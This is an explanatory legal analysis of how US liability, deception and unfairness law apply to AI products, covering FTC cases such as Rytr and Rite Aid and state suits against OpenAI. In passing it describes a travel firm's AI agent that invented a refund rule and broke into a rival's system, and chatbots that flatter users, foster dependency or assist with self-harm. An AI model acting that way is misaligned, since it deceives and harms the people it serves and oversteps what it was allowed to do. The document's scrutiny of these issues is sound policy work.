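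A second camp thinks that payment after harm cannot replace rules that apply before release. The disagreement sharpened in September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety was to make creators liable for what they build. *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026), by a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI industry, responds to similar arguments by others. Marcus agrees that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause, but denies that this is a reason not to regulate and adds that liability is pointless without regulation suited to AI.

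That last claim is too strong. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) explains that a company that expects to pay for harm has a financial reason to look for risks, test for them and build protections before release. Liability therefore encourages some of the precautions a safety rule would require, without an official having to know what they are.

The incentive weakens when the possible harm exceeds what the company could pay. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a system with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer can lose no more than it has, so its expected payment is only $100 million. Its financial incentive to take care is therefore one hundredth of what it should be. Money also cannot compensate people who have died. The case for rules before release is strongest for harms of this kind, and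 much weaker for something like the travel firm's false statement about refunds.

In a commentary published by LawAI, a legal research institute, Weil answers critics who claim that tort law cannot adequately address very large harms. He agrees that existing tort law does too little to deter them but thinks a reformed version could do more, for instance through punitive damages. He also expects harm from AI to be fairly easy to trace to particular systems and the people behind them. Mukherjee and Chang, by contrast, want strict liability because they think courts often won't be able to work out who did what. Weil wants it too, but because careful developers can still create large risks.

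### The case against expansive enforcement

Critics of overreach object to how agencies use their existing powers, including through settlements. A company under FTC investigation can litigate for years or sign a consent order. If it signs, the agency can apply a legal theory that a court might have rejected, and lawyers for other companies will read the order as a guide to what the agency tolerates. For example, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr after the agency's leadership changed. Until then, companies had to plan around a rule that may never have been the law, though supporters could call the reversal a successful correction. The harm is limited because a consent order binds only the company that signs it.

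Rytr also illustrates the complaint that regulators punish general-purpose tools for what their users do. Ferguson's dissent relied on the 1984 decision that protected sellers of video recorders. *Operational Agency* cites the same decision as one way a developer might escape liability. The two sides agree that the decision protects toolmakers, but disagree about whether an AI agent is enough like a video recorder, which copies only what its owner chooses, to deserve the same protection.

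The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre that applies economics to legal policy, commented on the FTC's proposed policy statement of July 2026. It objected that the agency had given companies little practical guidance about which conduct would break Section 5. More broadly, ICLE argues that an agency can err by failing to stop a harmful practice or by stopping a harmless one, and that the second error is harder to see because nobody notices the product or information that never appeared. For example, too broad a view of deception might lead AI companies to tell consumers less. ICLE also warns against guessing what a reasonable consumer expects from a new and quickly changing product, and says some cases will need consumer testing and economic analysis.

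ICLE thinks competition does part of a regulator's work, because people can compare chatbots and leave one that keeps making mistakes. When Google's chatbot produced ideologically charged falsehoods, for example, public criticism led the company to revise it quickly. But this depends on users noticing the error, and it doesn't protect outsiders such as the travel firm's rival, who never chose the product and cannot switch to another. ICLE still supports careful FTC cases against false advertising for AI products, and it thinks uniform federal policies may serve consumers better than a patchwork of state rules.

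Keith Fentonmiller makes a harsher version of the complaint in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026). The title refers to 1978, when the FTC proposed limits on television advertising of sugary foods to children. *The Washington Post* complained that the plan would turn the agency into a "great national nanny", and Congress cut back the agency's powers. Fentonmiller accuses the FTC of repeating the mistake with a "novel theory of deception" about chatbots, and says that its 2026 proposal does not identify one false advertisement or deceived consumer. By contrast, he approves of earlier cases in which the FTC acted against exaggerated claims for a "robot lawyer" and for software that detects AI-written text.

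The history supports this criticism. The cost-benefit test that Congress later adopted restrains only the unfairness power, and there is no equivalent test for deception. An agency that wants to influence how chatbots behave therefore has a reason to describe its concern as deception. But critics and courts can still insist on proof that the practice would mislead reasonable consumers.

Private liability suits raise a related worry about hindsight. A jury hears from the one person a product injured but not from the thousands it helped. Jurors also decide whether the company should have done more when they already know that the accident happened, which makes it look more predictable than it was. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) sets out and opposes a version of this position held by Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who wanted Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years.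 Frazier argued that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and disadvantage small developers, and that it was premature to rely on tort law while norms for AI were still forming.

The worry has a sound economic basis. Suppose a product is worth $100 million to society, its maker keeps $20 million of that, and it causes $30 million of harm that no reasonable precaution would prevent. Society is $70 million better off with the product. Under strict liability, the maker loses $10 million and withdraws it, unless it can raise the price. Under negligence, the maker would owe nothing if the court judged its precautions correctly. Strict liability avoids the hindsight problem because nobody has to judge the precautions, but it carries a greater risk that makers will withdraw useful products.

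Leaving losses with the people who suffer them also has drawbacks. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball likens today's advocates of AI liability to earlier generations of tort reformers, then admits that "they have a point". He asks whether individuals and small businesses with little technical knowledge should bear all the risk as AI systems make larger decisions. Neither Ball nor Frazier shows how many useful products have been kept off the market by liability, and those who see gaps in the law have no count of uncompensated victims.

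### Where the views part

Most of the disagreement comes down to five questions, which different courts and legislatures will have to settle.

1. **Whose statement or act is it?** Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, describes a German ruling that Google is liable for its AI search summaries because they express the company's own business activities. The court rejected the defence that users can check the answers for themselves. US courts need not follow it, and a harmful act that nobody requested is harder to attribute than a sentence on a company's website. An appellate decision about such an act would do the most to settle the question.

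2. **What counts as a product?** If an AI system is one, strict product liability applies to it. Herbosch stresses the resemblance to traditional products, while Mukherjee and Chang report that courts often treat software as information instead. State supreme courts can decide this for their own states, and legislatures can define the word.

3. **What care is due?** Supporters of existing law trust courts to work this out case by case. Those who see gaps doubt that care is enough, and critics of overreach fear that juries will demand too much of it. Appellate rulings on how much testing and monitoring a company owes would narrow the dispute, as would a statute that set a standard.

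4. **Is the output protected speech?** ICLE says that it is, and that the Constitution therefore limits what regulators can do about it. A federal trial judge in Florida was "not prepared" to accept that argument at an early stage of a suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies. Only the Supreme Court can settle the matter for the whole country.

5. **Can victims prove their case and collect?** Weil expects most harm to be traceable, and Mukherjee and Chang expect much of it not to be. Completed lawsuits will supply the evidence, by showing how often a company's records reveal the cause and how often the injured person is paid.

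## Deception: false claims about AI and false statements by AI

Deception law works best against a false statement that a person at the company wrote, usually in an advertisement. The FTC has obtained a series of settlements over claims about what AI products can do, and nine US states are suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT is safe. It is much less clear whether the ban on deception covers what a model tells people, or what its developer has tuned it to tell them. The legal authority on AI consists mainly of consent orders, undecided complaints and a proposed policy statement, although the underlying rules come from decades of litigation about other products.

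### Claims about what a product can do

In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. Three were against sellers of business schemes who promised buyers that AI would help them earn an income from online shops. The fourth was against Rytr, and the agency later set aside its order in that case. The fifth was against DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer".

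DoNotPay had told customers that they could sue for assault without a lawyer and produce valid legal documents in no time. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's and had not hired any lawyers. DoNotPay settled, agreeing to pay $193,000 and to warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal features. It also agreed not to claim that it could replace a professional unless it had evidence. The FTC made the settlement order final in early 2025.

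The allegation about testing matters because an advertiser must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The FTC therefore did not need to prove that the robot lawyer was worse than a human one, only that DoNotPay had no reasonable basis for saying otherwise. This helps regulators a great deal with AI products, whose performance varies by task and is expensive to measure. Sayyed (2026), who ran the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, argues in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* that traditional deception analysis applies "without modification" to specific claims that a company cannot support.

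The clearest example is the FTC's case against Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text. According to the complaint, the model behind the tool had been trained to classify academic writing, although Workado told customers that it had used a much wider range of material. Workado paid nothing, but the final order of August 2025 requires it to have evidence for any future claim of this kind, tell customers about the settlement and file compliance reports.

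The same month, the FTC sued Air AI, which sold conversational software that would supposedly replace human sales and customer service staff. The agency accused the company of misleading small businesses about how well the product worked, how much they would earn and whether they could get their money back. It alleged that some had lost as much as $250,000. The complaint also relied on FTC rules about telemarketing and business opportunities, probably because the agency can recover money more easily when a company has broken a rule.

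Cox Media Group settled for $930,000 in May 2026. It had offered advertisers a service named "Active Listening", which would supposedly use AI to target people based on conversations their devices picked up. *The FTC Has Policed 13 AI Cases. None Target Agent Behavior* (Nair, 2026) describes the tool as fictitious. If it had worked as advertised, the obvious complaint would have been about privacy.

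Nair counts at least 13 FTC actions since September 2024 and writes that all of them concerned marketing and none concerned how an AI agent behaved. The article's byline appears to belong to an AI persona, so the count is worth checking. The claim about marketing is too broad, because Rytr was among the original five cases and the FTC objected to what its tool could write, regardless of its advertisements. The claim about AI agents seems right, because Rytr's tool produced text when a customer asked for it, and Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, also describes the FTC's earlier AI work as largely about capability claims.

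Nair's total of nearly $51 million recovered is less reliable. Two settlements, the one with Cox and a $50 million one with a company called Growth Cave, add up to roughly that amount, so the total can include little from the others. Companies may also pay less than the settlement amount, because the FTC often suspends part of a judgment when a defendant lacks the money to pay.

These cases leave a large gap, because a company that accurately describes its AI agent, including its tendency to go wrong, has made no false claim about it. If the agent then harms someone, deception law is of little help.

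### Claims that a product is safe

Texas provided an early template for cases about safety. Pieces Technologies sold software that summarised patients' conditions for hospital staff, and it advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. The Texas attorney general alleged under the state's deceptive practices law that the figures were probably inaccurate. In September 2024 Pieces settled without paying a penalty or admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to explain what such figures meant and how it calculated them, and to tell customers about known harmful uses of its products.

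The claim was open to challenge because it contained a number. The suits against OpenAI are more ambitious because most of the statements they challenge contain no numbers.

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, on June 1, 2026. It accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication, the complaint's ten counts include claims under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act as well as negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. Florida also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

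On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed a suit in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. The main accusation is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe without a sound basis. The states object to several kinds of statement and signal:

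- general claims that ChatGPT is safe, trustworthy and reliable, some of them addressed to parents
- an age rating of 12 or 13 and over for the app
- a pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, which the states say OpenAI did not keep
- the company's nonprofit status, which it has since largely abandoned

The states contrast these statements with examples of ChatGPT assisting with violence or suicide, giving dangerous medical advice and encouraging delusions. They also say that some safeguards are easy to get around and that insiders had warned the company. Iowa adds a count about OpenAI's testing of AI agents.

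The eight states suing OpenAI all rely on their own consumer protection laws, and Montana also uses its privacy law. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they want civil penalties, damages and orders to change how ChatGPT works. Some also ask the courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. That restriction would go far beyond the usual remedy for false advertising, which is an order to stop making the claim or to make it true.

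OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take breaks. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes the company as adding that "no system can be perfect" and that it wants policies covering the whole industry. OpenAI had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. Those protections could help it argue that the product is reasonably safe today, but they are a weaker answer to the charge that it described an earlier version as safer than it was.

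The deception theory helps the states because they don't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which could be very hard. They have to show that OpenAI made a misleading claim about something material, and safety is almost certainly material to parents. If OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as suitable for teenagers while it knew of serious dangers to them, leaving out those dangers could make the promotion misleading even if every sentence in it was literally true.

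State penalties are also much heavier than those the FTC can normally impose for a first offence. Florida is asking for up to $10,000 per violation, so 100,000 violations could cost $1 billion. The court's method of counting violations may therefore matter more than any other ruling in the case. Florida's statute reserves these penalties for wilful violations, meaning the company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive, which is why the state emphasises internal warnings so heavily.

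Some of these statements would support a deception claim better than others. A court can compare an age rating with what the company knew about younger users. It could also check the pledge about computing power against OpenAI's records, but a broken promise was not necessarily a lie when it was made, and few parents chose a chatbot because of how OpenAI allocated its computing power. The claim of nonprofit status seems weaker still, since it was true for years and consumers could learn little about any product from it.

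*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the states' suits followed an $18 billion settlement in which Meta resolved claims about children's safety. The states' lawyers can point to that settlement as a recent success and as evidence of how much a large company may pay to end such cases, but it does not show that a court would accept the same theory against a chatbot.

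### What a model is tuned to say

The FTC's July 2026 proposal extends beyond what companies say about their models to how they train them. According to the law firm Steptoe, the FTC reasons that AI companies market their systems as tools for solving problems, which implies that the systems aim at the best answer the technology allows. Consumers therefore expect accuracy unless the company tells them otherwise, so a company that deliberately steers its system towards another goal without disclosing it is likely to deceive them, whatever its motive. The FTC's main example is a developer that trains its model to distort factual answers in order to correct "historical injustices".

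This theory is hardly controversial when applied to hidden payments. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to recommend a hotel and it favours hotels that secretly pay the developer. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026), written for a technology policy think tank, opposes the proposal but agrees that hidden advertising of this kind may be deceptive. The FTC has long taken the same view of search engines that don't label paid results. Deception law can therefore reach the way a developer tunes a model, at least when the developer is paid to favour certain answers. The dispute is about extending the theory to hidden opinions.

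Colorado's revised AI law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and PPC Land (2026) reports that each violation can cost up to $20,000. The FTC argues that a company might quietly distort accurate outputs to avoid liability for disparate impact, meaning results that are statistically worse for a protected group, and that it would then be deceiving its customers under federal law. The FTC concludes that federal law impliedly preempts, or displaces, the Colorado law to the extent that the two conflict.

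Sayyed's objection to this argument seems decisive. The FTC itself accepts that a company can avoid deceiving anyone by clearly disclosing what its system prioritises, so a company could adjust its outputs as Colorado requires, tell its users, and comply with both laws. Sayyed adds that courts give limited weight to an agency's view of preemption when the agency announces it outside formal procedures. The privacy advocacy group EPIC argues more broadly, in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), that the FTC cannot use a policy statement to block state AI laws, which Congress has considered doing but has so far failed to do.

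There is also little evidence of what consumers expect. The FTC says that over 90% of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them. Szóka and colleagues trace this figure to a report by the AI company Anthropic, in which 8.7% of users checked facts in their conversations with its chatbot, Claude. That percentage presumably leaves out users who checked an answer elsewhere. It also doesn't show why the others didn't check, and they may just have been busy. Sayyed notes that people can rely on an answer while expecting the system to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone. The usual way to resolve such doubts is to survey consumers. In 2017, a federal appeals court accepted survey evidence in a case about plastics that a company had described as biodegradable.

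EPIC believes that consumers instead expect companies to obey the law, including state laws against discrimination. It cites a July 2026 poll in which 75% of respondents supported making companies prove that AI systems used for decisions about jobs, loans and housing do not discriminate. This evidence is not much better than the FTC's, because people can support a rule without believing that chatbots already follow it.

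The National Consumer Law Center disputes the assumption that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. In its *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, Odette Williamson, the center's director of racial justice advocacy, says that testing systems and removing bias makes them more accurate. That is true in some cases. If a lender trains a model on old decisions in which loan officers wrongly turned down good applicants from one neighbourhood, the model will underrate people from that neighbourhood, and correcting it will improve its predictions. But if a developer adjusts the scores until two groups have equal approval rates even though they repay at different rates, the predictions will get worse. To prove deception, the FTC would have to show which kind of adjustment a company had made and that the company had hidden it.

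The FTC also objects to only some hidden goals. According to Sayyed, its examples of improper steering all concern goals such as "equity", while it exempts refusals to produce unlawful content and limits that protect cybersecurity. Most users may well expect those refusals, but the reasonable-consumer test depends on evidence of what people expect, not on which goals an agency approves of. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE?* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that all but one of the proposal's examples are hypothetical. The exception is a conventional case about exaggerated claims for a conversational AI tool.

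The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was still a proposal at the end of August, a month after comments closed, and the agency does not appear to have finalized it since. Even a final version would not bind the courts.

### Vague praise and disclaimers

Deception law tolerates puffery, which is obvious exaggeration or praise too vague to test. YouTube had said that everyone deserves to have a voice, and a conservative video producer argued that YouTube's treatment of the producer's videos made the statement false. In 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that the statement was puffery, because it was an opinion that nobody could prove or disprove.

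Szóka and colleagues think that most claims AI companies make about accuracy fall into the same category. They compare these claims to the *Encyclopedia Americana*'s promise of accuracy and fairness without "prejudice or bias of any kind". They also note that in 2004 the FTC's chairman declined to investigate the Fox News slogan "Fair and Balanced", because the agency could not have judged the slogan without judging the news.

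But publishers and broadcasters are not exempt when they make checkable claims. Szóka and colleagues describe a case against the publisher of a book about diabetes, in which a federal court in Maryland refused in 2020 to rule on whether the book's medical theories were sound. The court did find two false claims in the advertising, which it could do without taking a position on medicine. The publisher had said that the method had nothing to do with changing one's diet, though part of it was about diet. It had also said that science had proved the method could reverse diabetes in 28 days, though no test of this existed.

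The same approach separates the stronger AI cases from the weaker ones:

| Claim | Company | What could prove it false |
|---|---|---|
| The detector is 98% accurate | Workado | A test on texts whose origin is known |
| Severe hallucinations occur less than once in 100,000 | Pieces | A count of errors, once the company has defined "severe" |
| ChatGPT is safe | OpenAI | Proof of serious dangers that the company knew about and did not disclose, though people disagree about how much risk "safe" allows |
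| Grok is a "truth-seeking" companion | xAI | Probably nothing |

Safety claims fall between claims that can be tested objectively and those that can't. Szóka and colleagues argue that no agency could objectively test Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". This is fairly convincing for accuracy on disputed political questions, but less so for safety. Someone who buys a "safe" ladder expects it not to collapse in normal use, and a parent probably understands a "safe" chatbot to be one that won't help a child plan a suicide. The states will have a stronger case if they can tie "safe" to a specific claim, such as a test that OpenAI said it had run or a safeguard that it said was working.

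Disclaimers help a company only if they correct the particular false impression. The FTC's proposal requires a company that steers its outputs to disclose this prominently and persistently, and the agency says that a sentence in the terms of service would not be enough. Even Sayyed, who criticises the proposal, considers this part faithful to older cases. People who read a notice that "AI can make mistakes" would not learn from it that a developer has deliberately tuned the answers, or that a product sold as safe for teenagers has known dangers.

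### False statements that nobody intended

Section 5 does not require intent, so the question is whether a company has represented anything when its software composes a sentence that nobody there wrote or approved. The FTC's proposal partly resolves this. Under it, wrong answers caused by technical limits do not by themselves violate Section 5. On this view, the developer represents that the system is designed to be accurate, and one wrong answer does not make that false. Spencer Fane (2026), a law firm, warns that overstating how rarely a system makes mistakes could still be deceptive.

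This is sensible when a general chatbot gets a date wrong in a history essay, but much less convincing when a business uses a chatbot to describe its own prices and terms. The business knows its terms and has chosen the chatbot to explain them, and the customer has every reason to treat the answer as the company's word. A Canadian tribunal took much the same view in 2024 when it held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares, though it based its decision on negligence.

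The free-speech argument may make this problem worse for AI companies. Szóka and colleagues argue that when an AI system answers a question, its developer is speaking, and the Constitution therefore protects the answer. But if the answers are the company's speech, the company would struggle to disclaim responsibility for false ones. Szóka and colleagues could reply that most answers are not commercial speech, which is the only kind the FTC polices. That reply would protect the history essay, but not a statement about refunds from a firm that is trying to sell a ticket.

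The number of people misled would also matter in practice. The FTC is unlikely to bring a case over one wrong answer. It would have a much stronger case if a company's records showed that its chatbot had given hundreds of people the same false information, especially if the company had received complaints and left the chatbot running. A single wrong answer may be enough for a customer suing under state law, if the state allows private suits and the customer can prove a loss.

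The thirty-day refund rule that the travel firm's AI invented is probably a deceptive representation by the firm, because it is a specific false statement about the firm's own terms that would affect a decision to buy. A general warning that AI makes mistakes would probably not correct it. The developer is a less likely target unless it told the firm that its model did not make such errors.

An appellate decision about a false answer from a company's own sales or service chatbot would do the most to settle whether unintended outputs count as representations. The first rulings on safety claims will probably concern whether "safe" is a statement of fact or mere praise. Each state's courts will interpret their own statute, so the nine suits could produce different answers. The accuracy proposal needs a contested case in which the FTC presents survey evidence of what users expect and a court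 decides whether the developer's tuning misled them.

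## Unfairness: harm without a false claim

A company that describes its AI system accurately, or says nothing about it, can still break Section 5 by running it unfairly. Unfairness applies more directly than deception to how a company designs and operates a system, but it takes more proof. The two main AI cases ended in settlements, and the FTC has since withdrawn one of them. The closest court rulings concern older products.

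### What the FTC would have to prove

The FTC has to connect a system's errors to harm that people suffered or were likely to suffer. Software that misidentifies one shopper in a thousand hurts nobody until someone acts on the mistake. The harm does not have to be common if it is serious. In 1984 the FTC held that a tractor maker had acted unfairly by failing to warn of a rare hazard in which hot fuel sprayed from the tank and burned people. The same reasoning could apply to a developer whose chatbot very occasionally helps a user towards suicide.

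Whether people could reasonably have avoided the injury depends on what they knew and what choices they had. People can't avoid an AI system if they don't know it is being used to assess them. Useful evidence would include notices, settings and whether a human alternative was available.

Benefits are harder to assess because they depend on what the system is compared with. The most useful comparison is usually between the system as the company ran it and the same system with the missing precaution. The evidence would then be what the precaution would have cost and how much less useful it would have made the system.

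### Rite Aid's facial recognition

From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other wrongdoing. The software compared camera images of each visitor's face with a database of at least tens of thousands of people and sent an alert to employees' phones when it found a match. For most people in the database, Rite Aid instructed employees to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

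In a complaint filed in federal court, the FTC (2023) alleged five failures:

- **Risk assessment.** Rite Aid never considered what misidentification could do to shoppers, or whether it would happen more often to women and some racial groups. An internal presentation listed a single risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".
- **Testing.** The company did not test the software before using it or ask its vendors for test results, although the first vendor's contract disclaimed accuracy.
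- **Image quality.** It regularly enrolled blurred and badly lit photographs, against its own policy.
- **Training.** Employees did not learn how to compare faces, and the alerts generally left out the software's confidence score.
- **Monitoring.** Nobody tracked the rate of false matches. Over about eight months, employees recorded no outcome for roughly two-thirds of alerts.

One photograph uploaded in the Bronx produced more than 1,000 alerts within a few months, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of those alerts, and all the recorded outcomes were bad matches. Employees once called the police about a Black woman whom the software had matched to a picture of "a white lady with blonde hair". They also stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. They followed other shoppers, accused them of theft in front of their families, or made them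 leave without medicine.

These facts fit the test well. The FTC could point to searches, lost purchases and the danger of wrongful arrest as well as emotional distress. Shoppers could not avoid the system because Rite Aid did not tell them about it and told employees not to reveal it. The complaint dealt with benefits in one sentence, which would have been weak at trial. But the FTC had defined the practice as using facial recognition without reasonable steps to address false matches, so Rite Aid would have had to argue that testing and training were not worth their cost, not just that the cameras deterred theft.

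Rite Aid settled, and the FTC's proposed order would ban the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and make it delete the images and any algorithms built from them. The company would also have to tell people when it put them in a biometric security database or acted against them because of a match, and to stop using any such system if it could not control the risks. Because Rite Aid was in bankruptcy, the order needed approval from both the bankruptcy court and the district court. The FTC separately charged the company with violating a 2010 order on data security, which probably gave the agency more leverage. The commissioners voted 3–0, before either of the dissenters in the Rytr case had joined the agency.

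### Rytr's review writer

Rytr sold a writing assistant with 43 functions, including one for writing customer reviews. The FTC's *Complaint* gives the example of a user who entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo". The software wrote a review in the voice of a thrilled dog owner whose pet now shed less and had a shinier coat. The FTC charged Rytr with supplying the means to deceive. Ferguson rejected that theory, comparing the tool to a video recorder. The FTC also charged Rytr separately with unfairness.

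The FTC argued that Rytr's service was unfair because people who read the fake reviews would waste money on poor products and could not protect themselves, since the fakes looked genuine. It also argued that a service producing unlimited false reviews had no legitimate benefits. Rytr's records showed that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. Truth in Advertising (2024), a consumer group that supported the case, stressed that subscribers did not have to enter anything about their own experience of a product. Consumer Reports (2024) also urged the FTC to approve the settlement, calling the injury to consumers substantial and foreseeable.

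*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2024), which Ferguson joined, gave the main answer on unfairness. Holyoak objected that the FTC had not alleged that anyone posted any of the reviews. The complaint treated drafts as finished reviews, although Rytr offered up to three versions to compare, which suggests that it expected users to choose and edit. She said the FTC had also ignored the tool's benefits. It could help people write honest reviews they would not otherwise have bothered to write, and even an inaccurate draft could be useful. The sentence about shedding, for example, might remind a dog owner to mention that the shedding had got worse.

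Ferguson conceded that he might have supported the case if the review-writing tool really had no legitimate use. The FTC had acted for decades against makers of punch boards, which shops used to run illegal lotteries, but he thought the tool was plainly different.

The dissenters are persuasive about ordinary users but much less so about the heaviest ones. One subscriber generated over 83,000 reviews of packing and moving services, and another generated 39,200 in a month for "replica" designer handbags and watches. Holyoak acknowledged in a footnote that such reviews seemed likely to be fake if anyone used them. Congress banned practices that are *likely* to cause substantial injury, so the FTC should not have to find a posted review when numbers this large are so hard to explain innocently.

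A narrower charge would have been easier to defend. The FTC could have argued that Rytr acted unfairly by setting no limit on volume, since an honest customer has no need for a thousand reviews. Instead the order banned Rytr from offering any service dedicated to generating reviews, or promoted for that purpose, which also took the tool away from honest users. (Rytr had already withdrawn it.)

The FTC set the order aside on December 22, 2025, after the White House had told the agency to review past orders that might burden AI innovation. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* concluded that the complaint had failed to plead either a likely injury or a lack of offsetting benefits. Rytr agreed to the change, so nobody argued for keeping the order. Part of the reasoning is weak, because the FTC took the tool's ability to produce genuine-sounding reviews quickly as evidence of a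 legitimate use, when that ability helps a fraudster at least as much.

### What separates the two cases

Rite Aid's records showed employees expelling people because of matches that were probably false, while Rytr's showed only drafts. The companies also had different roles. Rite Aid was a deployer that chose the software, built the database and told its staff what to do after an alert. Rytr made a general tool, and its customers decided whether to post a false draft.

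In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court considered a website that let people create and send cheques without adequately checking that they controlled the bank account. Fraudsters used it to draw on strangers' accounts. The company blamed the fraudsters, but the court held it liable for unfairness because it had created and delivered the cheques and had reason to know about the fraud. The maker of an AI tool could therefore be liable for harm that a customer causes with it. A developer that kept supplying a voice-cloning service after repeated reports that fraudsters were using it would resemble Neovi more than Rytr, especially if the FTC could identify people who had lost money.

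### Flattery and emotional dependence

Some chatbots act as a friend or romantic partner, and even general ones may flatter users or agree with them too readily. Such designs can harm people even if the company says nothing false. The FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and young users in September 2025. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) lists the seven companies as Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The agency ordered them to report under a study power that does not require it to suspect anyone of breaking the law. They had 45 days to respond, according to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*.

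The advocacy group Public Citizen welcomed the inquiry and said that companies had used children to test products that "encourage dependency, and harvest intimate data". The group expected the FTC to examine how the companies make money from users' engagement. That matters for unfairness because a company that earns more when people stay longer has a reason to keep a harmful feature.

The inquiry has been slow to produce findings. Miller and Swift reported in late June that the study was still forthcoming and would inform the agency's enforcement strategy (*US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*, 2026). Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the FTC had chosen few companies because he did not want to describe an industry that had changed since the study began. By then, at least seven states had restricted how chatbots interact with minors.

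By October, Character Technologies was in bankruptcy. Forty attorneys general filed a notice in those proceedings, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). An investigation by several states had identified potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law. The company had voluntarily restricted minors' access to some features, but the attorneys general worried that a buyer could lift those restrictions. A court order could bind the buyer as well.

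Dependence alone would probably not count as substantial injury, since the FTC ordinarily excludes emotional harm. Self-harm and medical costs would count, but it would be hard to show that a chatbot's design caused them, because people who are already unhappy may seek out companion chatbots. The best evidence would be an experiment in which a company randomly gave users different versions. Suppose 90 of 100,000 teenagers who used a flattering version needed emergency care, compared with 40 of 100,000 who used a plainer one. The FTC could attribute about 50 of the 90 emergencies to the design without proving which 50.

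An adult can usually close the app, so the company has a good argument that adults could avoid the harm. That argument is weaker if the chatbot pleads with people not to leave, which is closer to what the servicemen did when they refused to reassemble a furnace. It is weaker still for children, who may not recognise manipulation and whose parents can't see private conversations. A user knows when a chatbot is playing a girlfriend, but may not know that its flattery about a business plan reflects how the developer trained it. A user who doesn't know this can hardly discount the praise before investing savings in the plan.

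On this analysis, the strongest unfairness case would challenge a specific feature that a company aimed at minors or kept after its own tests showed serious harm. A general complaint that chatbots are too agreeable would probably fail.

### People who never used the product

Congress required injury to "consumers", a term that covers more than a company's own customers. The people whose accounts fraudsters emptied in *Neovi* had never signed up for the website. Outsiders can also show more easily that they could not avoid the harm, because they did not choose the product.

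But the people harmed still have to be consumers. The Rytr complaint mentioned honest businesses losing sales to competitors with fake reviews, but that loss would count only if it led to worse products or less choice for the public. The travel firm's rival also has this problem, because the FTC treats small businesses as consumers when they buy something, and the rival bought nothing from the firm whose AI agent broke into its system. The FTC would probably need to show that the break-in exposed travellers' data or cost them money. A person attacked by a chatbot user is even harder to describe as a consumer. The FTC may soon have to decide who counts as one, since it has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over safety incidents (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

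### Weighing countless uses

Congress told the FTC to judge an "act or practice", so the agency can reasonably judge one feature of an AI system on its own. Nobody can add up all the benefits of an open-ended system, and the total would usually be large enough to outweigh almost any harm. Suppose a chatbot is worth $500 million a year to its users, and one feature that keeps them talking adds $5 million of that but causes $20 million of harm. The feature does four times as much harm as good, yet it would easily pass if its harm were weighed against the benefits of the whole chatbot.

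Holyoak resisted this approach in Rytr, arguing that consumers may benefit when a company bundles many tools without limits on use. Her argument is stronger for a model than for a set of writing tools. Rytr could remove its review writer and leave the other 42 functions alone, but training a chatbot to flatter less may also make it colder to a grieving user. The FTC would have to count that loss. It should compare the chatbot with a version the company could actually have released, including anything that version would do worse.

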